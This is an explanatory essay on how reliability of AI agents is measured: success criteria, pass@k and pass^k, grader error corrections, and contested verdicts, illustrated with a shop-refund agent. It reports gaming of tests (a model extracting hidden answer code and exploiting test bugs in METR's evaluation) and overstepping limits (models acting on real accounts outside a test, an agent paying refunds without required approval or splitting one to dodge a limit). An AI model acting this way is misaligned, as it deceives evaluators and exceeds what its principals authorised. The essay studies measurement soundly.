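# Defining a good agent decision: success criteria and the measurement of reliability

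## What a reliability figure for an agent is made of

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with access to software tools, that pursues a task over several steps and changes its environment, for example by editing files, booking flights or moving money. An agent's reliability is the rate at which it does what it should. Developers and buyers tend to state that rate as a single number, which they use to compare products or to decide how much supervision an agent needs.

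An agent's reliability figure depends on a prior statement of what the agent should do and on the person or program that checked its work against that statement. A reader can see neither in the figure. This hardly matters for tasks where everyone would accept the same answer, but much of an agent's work consists of decisions that two careful reviewers can judge differently. Anyone who wants to count good decisions therefore has to define a good decision first. Equipment testers, medical reviewers and decision analysts faced this problem before there were agents to test.

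### From a task to a verdict

For example, a shop might have an agent handle customer support. The agent may refund an unused item within 30 days of purchase, but it needs a manager's approval for any refund above $100. A tester gives it a task in which a customer wants a refund for an unworn coat bought twelve days ago for $140. The agent has tools for looking up orders, messaging the manager and issuing refunds.

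A run is one attempt by the agent at this task (many papers say "trial" or "sample"). The transcript is the full record of the run, including every message, tool call and result. The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, explains the difference between the transcript and the outcome with a flight booking. The agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the shop, the outcome is the entry in the refund ledger, whatever the agent told the customer.

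A grader then judges the run by applying the success criterion, the rule that defines which runs count as successes. Its verdict on each run is pass, fail or cannot tell. A grader can be a program, another language model or a person, and it often combines several checks. For a refund task, Anthropic sketches a grader that checks that the ticket was resolved, the refund was processed, the agent verified the customer's identity, the amount was $100 or less, and the conversation took no more than ten turns. It also uses a language model to judge whether the agent showed empathy. If a run must satisfy every check, the checks together produce a single pass or fail.

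A verdict also depends on which part of the record the grader checks. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had agents serve simulated customers of an online shop and an airline under a written policy. Their grader compares the final database with the correct one for the task and checks the agent's replies for required facts. This check is fast and objective, but the tasks must be designed carefully so that each has exactly one correct final state. For the shop tasks, the researchers ran an agent on each task more than 40 times and checked every task with a low or zero success rate for ambiguous instructions. They warn that passing may be necessary but not sufficient for success. For example, an agent could issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy forbids, and still produce the correct database.

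Suppose the agent handles the coat refund in ten runs, and the customer gets $140 back every time. In eight runs, the agent asks the manager and waits for approval. In the other two, it issues the refund immediately. A grader that checks only the refund ledger passes all ten runs, giving a pass rate (the share of runs that pass) of 1.0. A grader that reads the transcripts and applies the approval rule passes eight, giving a pass rate of 0.8.

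### What engineers mean by reliability

Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure", for a given time interval and under given conditions. Electropedia defines failure as "loss of ability to perform as required". Both definitions depend on a requirement, so without a stated one, none of the agent's ten runs with the coat is a failure, even though two went differently from the other eight.

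In *Reliability*, a short tutorial written at NASA, Adams treats a reliability statement as complete only when it gives a probability, the item's intended function, a length of time and the conditions. His example is an aircraft navigation set that has a 0.9991 probability of operating as a named document requires for the next ten hours in flight. Someone had to write that document before anyone could calculate the probability. Adams leaves it to the customer to define the function, because "what is success to one person may be defined as failure by another".

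Most of this carries over to agents with small changes. A support agent has no obvious hours of service, so the natural unit is the request. This fits the engineering definition, since Electropedia allows operating cycles in place of clock time, and Adams counts demands for a device such as a car starter. The conditions take more care to specify. They include the agent's model, instructions and tools and, above all, the requests people send it. Roltsch (2025), in *Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing*, cites a definition from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in which the probability of a software failure depends on the inputs as well as the defects in the code. A shop that tests its agent only on polite customers with receipts therefore hasn't measured how reliable it is with other customers. Roltsch also wants failure defined in writing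 before testing starts, arguing that testers cannot evaluate a system objectively until they know what counts as a failure.

The same literature also uses "reliability" to describe graders, which is easy to confuse with the reliability of an agent. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on the evaluation of agents, defines inter-rater reliability as the degree to which raters agree on the same outcome, whether the raters are people, language models or other agents. An agent could handle the coat identically in all ten runs while two reviewers disagree about whether a thumbs-up from the manager amounts to approval. The reviewers could also agree that the agent gets it wrong every time. Statistics such as kappa measure this agreement, and a high value is not evidence that the agent works. However, the agent's pass rate is an average of the graders' verdicts, so graders who disagree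 can report different rates for the same agent.

### Pass rate, pass@k and pass^k

A language model samples its output, so an agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at the same task in the next. Testers therefore run each task several times. If c of n runs succeed, the pass rate for the task is c/n. Two other measures apply to groups of k runs, and they depend on very different qualities in an agent.

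Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) adopted it from earlier work and introduced the estimator now in common use. In that paper, OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples per problem. Pass@k is a sensible measure for code, at least where good tests exist, because a programmer can run the tests, keep the program that works and delete the others. A shop cannot delete a refund it paid by mistake, so for work of that sort Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the probability that all k runs of the same task succeed.

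They estimate it from the observed runs as

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts every group of k runs that one could pick from the n observed, and the numerator counts the groups made up entirely of successes. If there are fewer than k successes the estimate is zero. The matching estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k), which is one minus the share of groups made up entirely of failures.

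For the coat under the approval rule, n is 10 and c is 8. With k = 3, there are 120 ways to pick three of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 56/120, or 0.47. The estimate of pass@3 is 1, because only two runs failed and any three must therefore include a success. The same ten runs support a success rate of 80%, a pass@3 of 100% and a pass^3 of 47%, so a vendor who says only that the agent is "reliable" has not specified which figure they mean.

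Cubing the pass rate instead of using the counting formula gives 0.51, but this method overestimates reliability on average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain why in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Cubing amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so one success can count several times, and because the power function is convex, chance fluctuations in the pass rate raise the average result. Suppose an agent has a true success probability of 0.5 on some task, so that pass^2 is 0.25, and a tester makes two runs. The tester sees two successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and none a quarter of the time. Squaring the pass rate gives 1, 0.25 and 0 in those cases, which averages to 0.375. The counting formula gives 1, 0 and 0, which averages to the correct 0.25.

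An evaluator also has to compute pass^k for each task before averaging over tasks. Milletarì and Kundu imagine an agent that faces two tasks. It succeeds with probability 0.2 on the task that makes up three quarters of the demand, and with probability 0.8 on the other. Its overall pass rate is 0.35, and cubing that gives 0.04. But if a task is drawn from this mix and run three times, the chance that all three runs succeed is about 0.13, nearly all of it from the easier task.

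The measures can differ widely in practice. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent built on GPT-5 reached about 78% on pass@10 and about 36% on pass^10 on OSWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent operates a desktop computer. The agent therefore solved about 36% of the tasks in all ten runs, about 22% in none, and about 42% in some but not all. These figures describe one agent on one benchmark, and part of the inconsistency came from instructions that left the success criterion open. They still separate the tasks the agent always solved from those it sometimes solved, which a score from a single run would not.

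In the same paper's baseline of three runs per task, the GPT-5 agent had a pass rate of 0.576 and a pass^3 of 0.454. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^3 would have been about 0.19. The higher figure suggests that its successes were clustered on tasks it could do nearly every time.

A low pass^k can mean that the agent's answers vary between attempts or that it makes the same mistake each time. To distinguish the two, *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for auditing medical reasoning in health records, also reports the share of cases on which all k attempts return the same answer, right or wrong. Subtracting pass^k from that share gives the share of cases on which the system repeats the same error in every attempt. In the shop example, an agent that always counts the 30 days from the wrong date would raise this figure. It probably needs a different repair from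 an agent that applies the approval rule four times in five.

### One agent and one grader

Milletarì and Kundu, who work at Microsoft, arrange all of these quantities in a hierarchy. A scenario is a set of tools and a starting state, such as a retail support desk; a scenario contains many tasks; and the agent makes several runs at each task. Write x for the task, y for what happens in one run, and r(x,y) for the verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The success probability of the task is then

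ρ(x) = E[r(x,y)]

that is, the average verdict over all the runs that the agent might produce on x. The definition holds "for a fixed agent configuration and grader". The agent enters through y, since its model, instructions and tools determine which runs are likely. The grader enters through r. Replace either one and ρ(x) can change, so a task has no success probability of its own, and strictly speaking neither has an agent.

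In the coat example, both graders score the same ten runs of the same agent. For a run without approval, r is 1 under the ledger grader and 0 under the transcript grader, and this difference alone moves the estimate of pass^3 from 1.0 to 0.47. In a real test described by Anthropic, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking task from a successor to τ-bench. The model failed the task as written, although Anthropic thought it had found a better solution for the user. A grader that scored runs by the user's interest would have recorded a success.

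The same framework shows how much a pass rate can wander by chance. Over M tasks drawn independently from some larger population, the variance of the average pass rate is

(variance between tasks + average sampling variance within a task) / M.

Running each task more times reduces only the sampling variance within tasks. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu obtained an average of 0.48 with a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave the same average but a standard error of 0.025, about a third of the correct value. This narrowed the 95% confidence interval from 0.34–0.63 to 0.43–0.53. They add that no number of runs can correct for a set of tasks that misrepresents the work the agent will do.

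They also compared a model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after further training, on about 100 tasks in each of five business settings. In banking support, the pass rate rose from 0.479 to 0.624. Across all the settings, the estimates of pass^k rose but pass@20 barely changed, so reporting only pass@20 would have shown almost no improvement. They conclude that the training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

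These formulas account for chance in the runs and in the selection of tasks, but not for a grader that applies the wrong rule. The shop could run its agent on the coat task a thousand times, grade every run from the refund ledger, and get a pass rate close to 1.0 with a very narrow margin of error, even if the agent paid one refund in five without asking the manager.

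## How an unclear criterion distorts the figure

A tester can learn something about an agent's reliability without defining success. After ten runs of the coat task, the tester can compare the transcripts, without a grader, to see whether the agent used the same tools in the same order and at about the same cost. If such comparisons captured most of what people want from a reliable agent, an unclear success criterion would do little harm.

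### Reliability without a criterion

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, come closest to this idea. They wanted reliability measures that add information beyond an agent's success rate, and they took four dimensions from safety engineering: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They define twelve metrics within these dimensions, on scales where 1 is the best score.

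| Metric | What it compares | Label it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Verdicts on repeated runs of a task | Success |
| Consistency of action types | The mix of actions in repeated runs | None |
| Consistency of action order | The sequence of actions in repeated runs | None |
| Resource consistency | Cost, time and calls in repeated runs | None in the formula |
| Fault robustness | Pass rates with and without tool failures | Success |
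| Environment robustness | Pass rates with original and altered data formats | Success |
| Prompt robustness | Pass rates with original and reworded instructions | Success |
| Calibration | Stated confidence and actual pass rate | Success |
| Discrimination | Confidence on successful and on failed tasks | Success |
| Brier score | Confidence and verdict, task by task | Success |
| Compliance | Tasks with and without a broken rule | Violation |
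| Harm severity | How serious the violations were | Violation |

Seven of the twelve metrics require each run to be judged a success or a failure. Outcome consistency, for example, is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the pass rate on a task. The value for a task is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. For the ten coat runs, it is 0.36 under the grader that checks for the manager's approval and 1.0 under the grader that checks only the ledger.

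Measuring compliance and harm severity requires determining whether the agent broke a rule, and how badly. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check the transcripts against written constraints, and they had to settle questions of interpretation in those constraints beforehand. Under one constraint, an agent that refuses to cancel a booking has done nothing wrong if the policy forbids the cancellation, even though the customer asked for it.

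Two of the remaining three metrics compare the agent's actions across runs. For the mix of actions, the tester counts how often each type occurs in each run and measures how far the resulting distributions diverge. For the order, the tester counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence into another's, and divides by the length of the longer sequence. The third metric, resource consistency, compares the runs' use of resources such as money and time. Its formula doesn't include a success label, but the paper's appendix restricts the metric to successful runs, so as not to confuse variation in resource use with failure. A tester who follows the appendix therefore needs a success label for this metric too.

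These metrics measure repeatability. Suppose the eight coat runs with approval each consist of three actions (look up the order, message the manager, issue the refund) and the other two runs skip the message. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 16 combine a run with approval and a run without it, and each of these differs by one action in three. The consistency of action order is therefore 1 − (16/45)(1/3), or 0.88. An agent that skipped the message in all ten runs would score 1.0.

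Repeatability is still useful to know because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that fails on the same tasks every time is easier to debug and restrict than one that fails on different tasks each time. But the tester needs a criterion to find out which tasks the agent fails.

Their main finding also depends on verdicts. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026. Each model attempted every task in two benchmarks five times: GAIA, whose questions require web browsing and work with files, and the airline tasks of τ-bench. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, while the overall reliability score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Some models were more consistent on the harder GAIA tasks, probably because they failed them every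 time.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide rare but severe failures. The three metrics whose formulas don't use a verdict make up two ninths of the score by weight, and the other seven ninths can change whenever the verdicts change.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such verdicts are hard to define. They call failure "ambiguous" for agents, since an agent can reach a correct outcome by an unsafe route, or produce an outcome that looks acceptable but violates an unstated constraint. In these cases, the criterion may not determine the verdict. A grader can also misapply a clear criterion. The two problems look the same in a pass rate, but statistical methods can often correct for a grader's mistakes and not for an unclear criterion.

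### When the criterion has two readings

Take two readings of a criterion, A and B, and apply both to the same runs. Each pass rate splits into the runs that pass under both readings and the runs that pass under only one:

P(A passes) = P(both pass) + P(A passes, B fails)

P(B passes) = P(both pass) + P(A fails, B passes)

The shared term cancels, so the two pass rates differ by

P(A passes, B fails) − P(A fails, B passes).

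This difference depends on the agent, the tasks and the two readings. More runs give a more precise estimate of it but do not make it smaller.

Suppose the shop runs the coat task 100 times. In 70 runs the manager writes "approved" and the agent pays. In 18 runs the agent pays without asking. In the other 12 the manager replies with a thumbs-up and the agent pays. These 12 are contested cases, because they pass if a thumbs-up counts as approval and fail if it doesn't. The pass rate is 70% under the strict reading and 82% under the lenient one. With 100 runs, the standard error of the 70% figure is about 4.6 percentage points. With 10,000 runs and the same proportions, it would fall to about half a point, but the two pass rates would still be 12 points apart.

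A tester might drop the contested runs, which gives 70 passes in 88 runs, or 79.5%. This choice isn't neutral, because it produces the same figure as assuming that the contested runs would have passed as often as the clear ones. Nothing in the data supports that assumption, since none of the 12 contested runs pass under the strict reading and all of them pass under the lenient one.

The gap widens for measures that require repeated success. The chance that five runs all succeed is about 0.17 if the true success probability is 0.70 and about 0.37 if it is 0.82, so the lenient reading more than doubles the figure. (The counting formula for pass^5 gives 0.16 and 0.36 for these 100 runs.)

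Two readings can also disagree about many runs and still produce similar pass rates. If 7 of the 12 contested runs passed only under reading A and the other 5 only under reading B, the rates would be 77% and 75%. Someone who compared only these rates would think the choice of reading hardly mattered, although it decides whether one run in eight passes.

If nobody can settle the contested cases, the tester can report a lower bound that counts them all as failures and an upper bound that counts them all as passes. The gap between the two bounds is the share of contested cases. Econometricians call this approach partial identification. The data limit a quantity to an interval, and only a further assumption or decision can narrow it to a point. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) applies the approach to language models used as raters, and traces bounds for misclassified outcomes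 to work by Horowitz and Manski in 1995 and by Molinari in 2008.

Each bound has its own sampling error, so for the 100 coat runs the 95% margins widen the interval from 70–82% to about 61–90%. With 10,000 runs, the interval would shrink to about 69–83%, and further testing would barely narrow it. The bounds may still be enough for a decision. A shop that requires a 60% pass rate can accept this agent under either reading, but one that requires 75% has to decide what a thumbs-up means.

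### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, met this problem on a large scale in June 2026, when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

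The contested cases were runs in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The estimate depended on how METR treated those runs.

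| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. According to Transformer, the standard rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. If the cheating runs count as successes, the estimate lies far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The confidence intervals don't resolve this, because each one accounts only for chance variation under one way of treating the cheating runs, not for the choice between treatments. Discarding the runs didn't resolve it either, because that left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model.

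METR's standard rule clearly counts cheating as failure, but it only applies once someone has classified a run as cheating. METR writes that the measurement depended heavily on how cheating was detected as well as how it was treated. It also thinks that the exact wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The appropriate treatment also depends on the question being asked. A buyer who wants properly finished work has good reason to count an exploited test as a failure. For someone estimating what the model can do, the same run may be uninformative, because it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task legitimately.

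METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, which also reviewed METR's post before publication.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Even after the shop settles that a thumbs-up counts as approval, the grader may misjudge some runs because it lacks a check or misreads a transcript. Two numbers describe how often it judges correctly: sensitivity (Se), the share of good runs that it passes, and specificity (Sp), the share of bad runs that it fails.

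Let p be the true success rate. Good runs make up a share p of all runs, and the grader passes Se of them. Bad runs make up the remaining 1 − p, and the grader wrongly passes 1 − Sp of them. The observed pass rate is therefore

q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with a language model grader that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If 500 of 1,000 runs are good, the grader passes 450 of the good runs and 150 of the bad ones, so the agent's measured success rate is 60% when its true rate is 50%. For an agent with a true rate of 90%, the measured rate is 84%. The two kinds of error cancel only at a true rate of 75%. The measured rate overstates the agent's success below that point and understates it above. The difference between the two agents also shrinks from 40 points to 24.

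Anyone who knows Se and Sp can reverse the calculation. Solving the equation for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the observed 60%, it gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30/0.60 = 50%, the true rate.

In practice, testers estimate Se and Sp from a calibration set, a sample of runs that both people and the grader have judged. Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both this sample and the test itself. In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as intended. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true rate.

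### When measurement becomes guessing

The equation for the observed rate can also take the form

q = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)·p.

If Se + Sp = 1, the second term disappears and q equals 1 − Sp, whatever the value of p. The observed rate then contains no information about the agent, because the grader's verdict is statistically independent of whether the run was good. Lee and colleagues mention the extreme case of a grader that passes everything, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. A grader that passes 90% of runs at random, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1, is no better, because it gives the best and worst agents the same 90% pass rate.

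A grader that passes 90% of runs at random can still have high accuracy. If 95% of an agent's runs are good, it gives the right verdict on 86% of all runs. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor test of a grader. Statisticians use Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 0 for any grader that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes something close to the extreme case in a working product. The authors' company, Lumivate, has an agent that takes food and drink orders in conversation, and an automatic gate passes or fails each conversation. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate responded only to technical breakdowns and a few fixed checks, so the quality of the agent's work had almost no effect on its verdicts. Zhang and colleagues note that the Rogan-Gladen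 correction cannot recover the true failure rate when the observed rate is zero.

### The correction in practice

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply such corrections to language models that act as graders, and the results depend on how good the grader is. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a favourable case. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. In a calibration set of 164 pairs, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a J of 0.84. An observed rate of 10% then becomes a corrected rate of about 8%. An observed rate below 3.2% would give a negative corrected rate, which the study sets to zero. The correction assumes that the model's error rates stay the same across all 65,704 pairs in the study.

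Small calibration sets can make corrected rates unreliable even when the formula applies. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a case in which specificity was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. Lee and colleagues give an example in which a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 calibration items.

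A tester with 200 human verdicts could also calculate the pass rate from those alone, without the language model. Lee and colleagues work out when the model is worth using. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, their condition implies that both must exceed about 0.85 for the model to reduce the uncertainty at all, and about 0.96 if the agent's true success rate is 95%. They tried seven language models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

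The assumption of constant error rates matters most when a tester compares two systems. In Lee and colleagues' framework, a tester can estimate Se and Sp once and reuse them if they stay the same in every test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a comparison in which this assumption failed. Mistral Large graded two other language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

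This happened because the grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its J was 0.094 for Gemma, with an interval that included zero, and 0.382 for Qwen. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every other error. A one-point error in the observed rate shifts the corrected rate by 1.7 points when J is 0.6, and by more than ten when J is 0.094. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval for the difference then ran from −64 to +53 points.

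Fiedler got better results with a method that starts from human verdicts on each model's own answers and uses the grader only to refine them. When the grader is uninformative, this method falls back on the human verdicts. In the biology test it put the right model ahead but estimated the lead at about 15 points, which was too high. All of these tests concern single answers to questions, and an agent's transcript may well be harder to judge.

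### Grader errors in repeated runs

Correcting the average pass rate does not necessarily correct pass^k, which also depends on how grading errors are distributed across tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds but the grader wrongly fails 5% of its runs, so the observed pass rate is 95%. If the errors occur at random across runs, pass^8, the chance that eight runs of a task all pass, is 0.95^8, or about 0.66. If the errors instead come from faulty answer keys for 5% of the tasks, the grader fails every run of those tasks and passes every run of the others, so pass^8 averages 0.95.

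If the errors are random, dividing the observed pass^8 by 0.95^8 recovers the true value of 1. If they come from faulty tasks, the same division gives 0.95/0.663, or 1.43, which can't be a probability. A tester who wants to correct pass^k therefore has to check whether the false fails cluster on particular tasks.

The errors did cluster in τ-bench. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues based their main results on the other 26 and then compared the two sets. Accuracy was higher on the clean tasks, and the agents' confidence matched their results better, because a faulty answer key makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve. One would expect this when errors stay with a task, because an agent that fails a task every time counts as perfectly consistent.

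False fails become a more serious problem as agents improve. Take a grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 and an agent that succeeds 99% of the time. In 10,000 runs, the grader fails 495 of the 9,900 good runs and 95 of the 100 bad ones, so 84% of the failures it records are false. If the agent improves to 99.9%, about 98% of the recorded failures are false. The agent now fails a tenth as often, but its observed pass rate has risen only from 94.1% to 94.9%, an increase smaller than the standard error of a 500-run test.

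### Why the correction needs a reference verdict

Sensitivity is the share of good runs that a grader passes, so calculating it requires knowing which runs are good. The correction takes this knowledge from the human verdicts in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues assume, in a footnote, that the people who supply the verdicts agree or that a protocol fixed in advance resolves their disagreements. An undetermined criterion does not meet this assumption.

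Suppose a tester applies the correction to the 100 coat runs anyway, using a grader that accepts a thumbs-up and therefore passes 82 of them. If the people who label the calibration set also accept a thumbs-up, the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 1, and the corrected rate stays at 82%. If they require written approval, the grader has wrongly passed 12 of 30 bad runs. Its specificity is then 0.6, and the corrected rate is (0.82 + 0.6 − 1)/0.6, or 70%. Both calculations are correct. The correction adjusts the pass rate to match the labellers' reading of the criterion, but it cannot show whether the shop should adopt that reading or the grader's.

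Statisticians can estimate error rates without a reference verdict, using methods that go back to Dawid and Skene in 1979. These methods compare several raters who judge the same items. They usually assume that the raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Without some such assumption, the data support only bounds on those rates, as *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* explains. Language models with similar training data could easily share their mistakes. The methods also assume that each item has a true answer, which is in doubt for a contested case.

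A tester who knows the grader's error rates only roughly can still put bounds on the true pass rate. If the observed pass rate is 60%, the sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95, and the specificity is between 0.6 and 0.8, then the true rate is between 36% and 62%. The ranges for sensitivity and specificity must also come from runs whose correct verdicts are known.

Evaluators often combine several people's ratings of an item into a single "gold" label, then choose the language model that agrees with these labels most often. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) argues that for many items no such label may exist, because the criterion is ambiguous or the raters disagree on principle. In its experiments, the usual procedure sometimes selected models that performed up to 34% worse than those chosen by other methods. In the shop, a majority vote among reviewers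 would produce a label for each of the 12 thumbs-up runs, even though the shop had never decided whether a thumbs-up counts as approval.

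## What a standard for one decision has to state

The shop could settle all 12 thumbs-up runs with one sentence saying whether a thumbs-up from the manager counts as approval. Other gaps in a criterion also produce contested cases, and a tester who knows where to look can find them before grading. Anthropic's test of whether a task is ready for use is that two experts who judge a run separately should reach the same verdict. It warns that two engineers can read the same specification and form different ideas of how the agent should handle unusual cases.

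A standard for a single decision tends to have gaps in seven places: the unit the grader judges, the required result, the information the agent had or should have sought, the actions it was authorised to take, side effects, acceptable alternatives to completing the task, and whose interest comes first in a conflict. A gap in any of these can change the verdict on the coat refund.

### The unit and the result

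Suppose the agent looks up the order, pays the $140 without asking, notices its mistake and cancels the payment. It then messages the manager, gets approval and pays again. A grader that judges the end state passes this run, because the customer has one approved refund. A grader that judges each action separately finds that one of the five, the first payment, was wrong. A grader that judges the whole run needs a rule for mistakes that the agent corrects itself.

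*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a quite precise rule from Vyatkin and colleagues for judging single actions. A response is correct if the task needed no tool and the agent called none, or if the task needed tools and every tool and parameter matched the reference answer. Under this rule, a refund of $14 instead of $140 counts as incorrect, but so does any valid route that the reference answer leaves out.

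A percentage means little unless the reader knows whether it counts actions or runs. If each of the five actions in a run is correct 98% of the time and the errors are independent, only about 90% of runs contain no error, so a vendor could truthfully quote either figure for the same agent.

The required result can also be ambiguous. "Refund the customer" doesn't settle whether an agent that issues $140 in store credit and closes the ticket has succeeded, so the shop has to specify the amount, the form of payment and perhaps a deadline. It also has to specify the correct end state if the manager refuses the refund, which is an unchanged ledger and a customer who knows why the refund was refused. A grader that accepts only a refund would fail the agent for obeying the manager.

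### Information and authority

Suppose the customer tells the agent that the coat is unworn, and the agent gets approval and pays. The agent never opened a warehouse note in the order record that mentions make-up on the collar. Its decision was good given what it knew, but not given what it could have found with one more lookup. If the warehouse had added the note an hour after the payment, no lookup would have helped, and the bad result would have been bad luck. The shop can separate these cases by listing the records that the agent must check before it pays.

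The tester must also give the agent any information the verdict depends on. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look for it at one particular path, an agent can fail through no fault of its own.

The shop set a $100 limit on the agent's authority but didn't write down whether it applies to a payment or to an item. The agent could split the coat refund into two payments of $70 and never message the manager. The verdict on that decision depends on which meaning applies, and the shop almost certainly meant an item.

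A standard can prohibit specific actions and allow all others, or it can define a scope and forbid anything outside it. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) combines the two by defining cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that the agent takes to achieve the task's goal. No rule explicitly prohibits the two $70 payments, so a grader could fail them only by finding them out of scope.

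The shop's software may also allow more than the shop has authorised. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the software around a language model does much to determine which actions are available to it. If the refund tool required an approval code for every item above $100, the agent couldn't break the rule and nobody would need to test whether it did. If the tool accepts any payment, whether the agent follows the rule depends on its instructions and judgement, so the tester has to test this.

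### Side effects

In another run, the agent gets approval and refunds the $140, but it also changes the customer's saved address to match the return label, which nobody asked it to do. A grader that checks only the refund ledger will miss this change. Comparing the whole customer database before and after the run would reveal it, but would still miss an email to the wrong person. Anthropic reports that Descript tests whether its video-editing agent avoids breaking things separately from whether it does what the user asked and does it well.

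A ban on all side effects would be too strict because it would also forbid the message to the manager. A more workable test is whether the task required the action. AISI reasoned similarly after OpenAI's models acted outside a test environment. According to OpenAI, AISI considered the actions unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services beyond the test's boundary and because the task did not require them. Under such a rule, the shop would accept the message to the manager and reject the change of address.

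### Refusing, asking and handing over

Suppose the manager doesn't reply for an hour. The agent tells the customer that approval is pending and passes the case to a member of staff. Most shops would call this a good decision, but a grader that checks only for a refund would mark the run as a failure because the customer doesn't have one yet. The standard has to pass an agent for refusing, asking or handing over when that is the right thing to do.

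The standard also has to identify the cases where these choices are wrong. An agent that hands over every request will never break a refund rule, but it saves nobody any work. If a customer returns an unused $60 scarf a week after buying it, handing over the request should count as a failure. Anthropic advises testers to include cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't, because testing only one kind leads to one-sided agents. If every test case were a refund above $100, an agent that always consulted the manager would pass them all.

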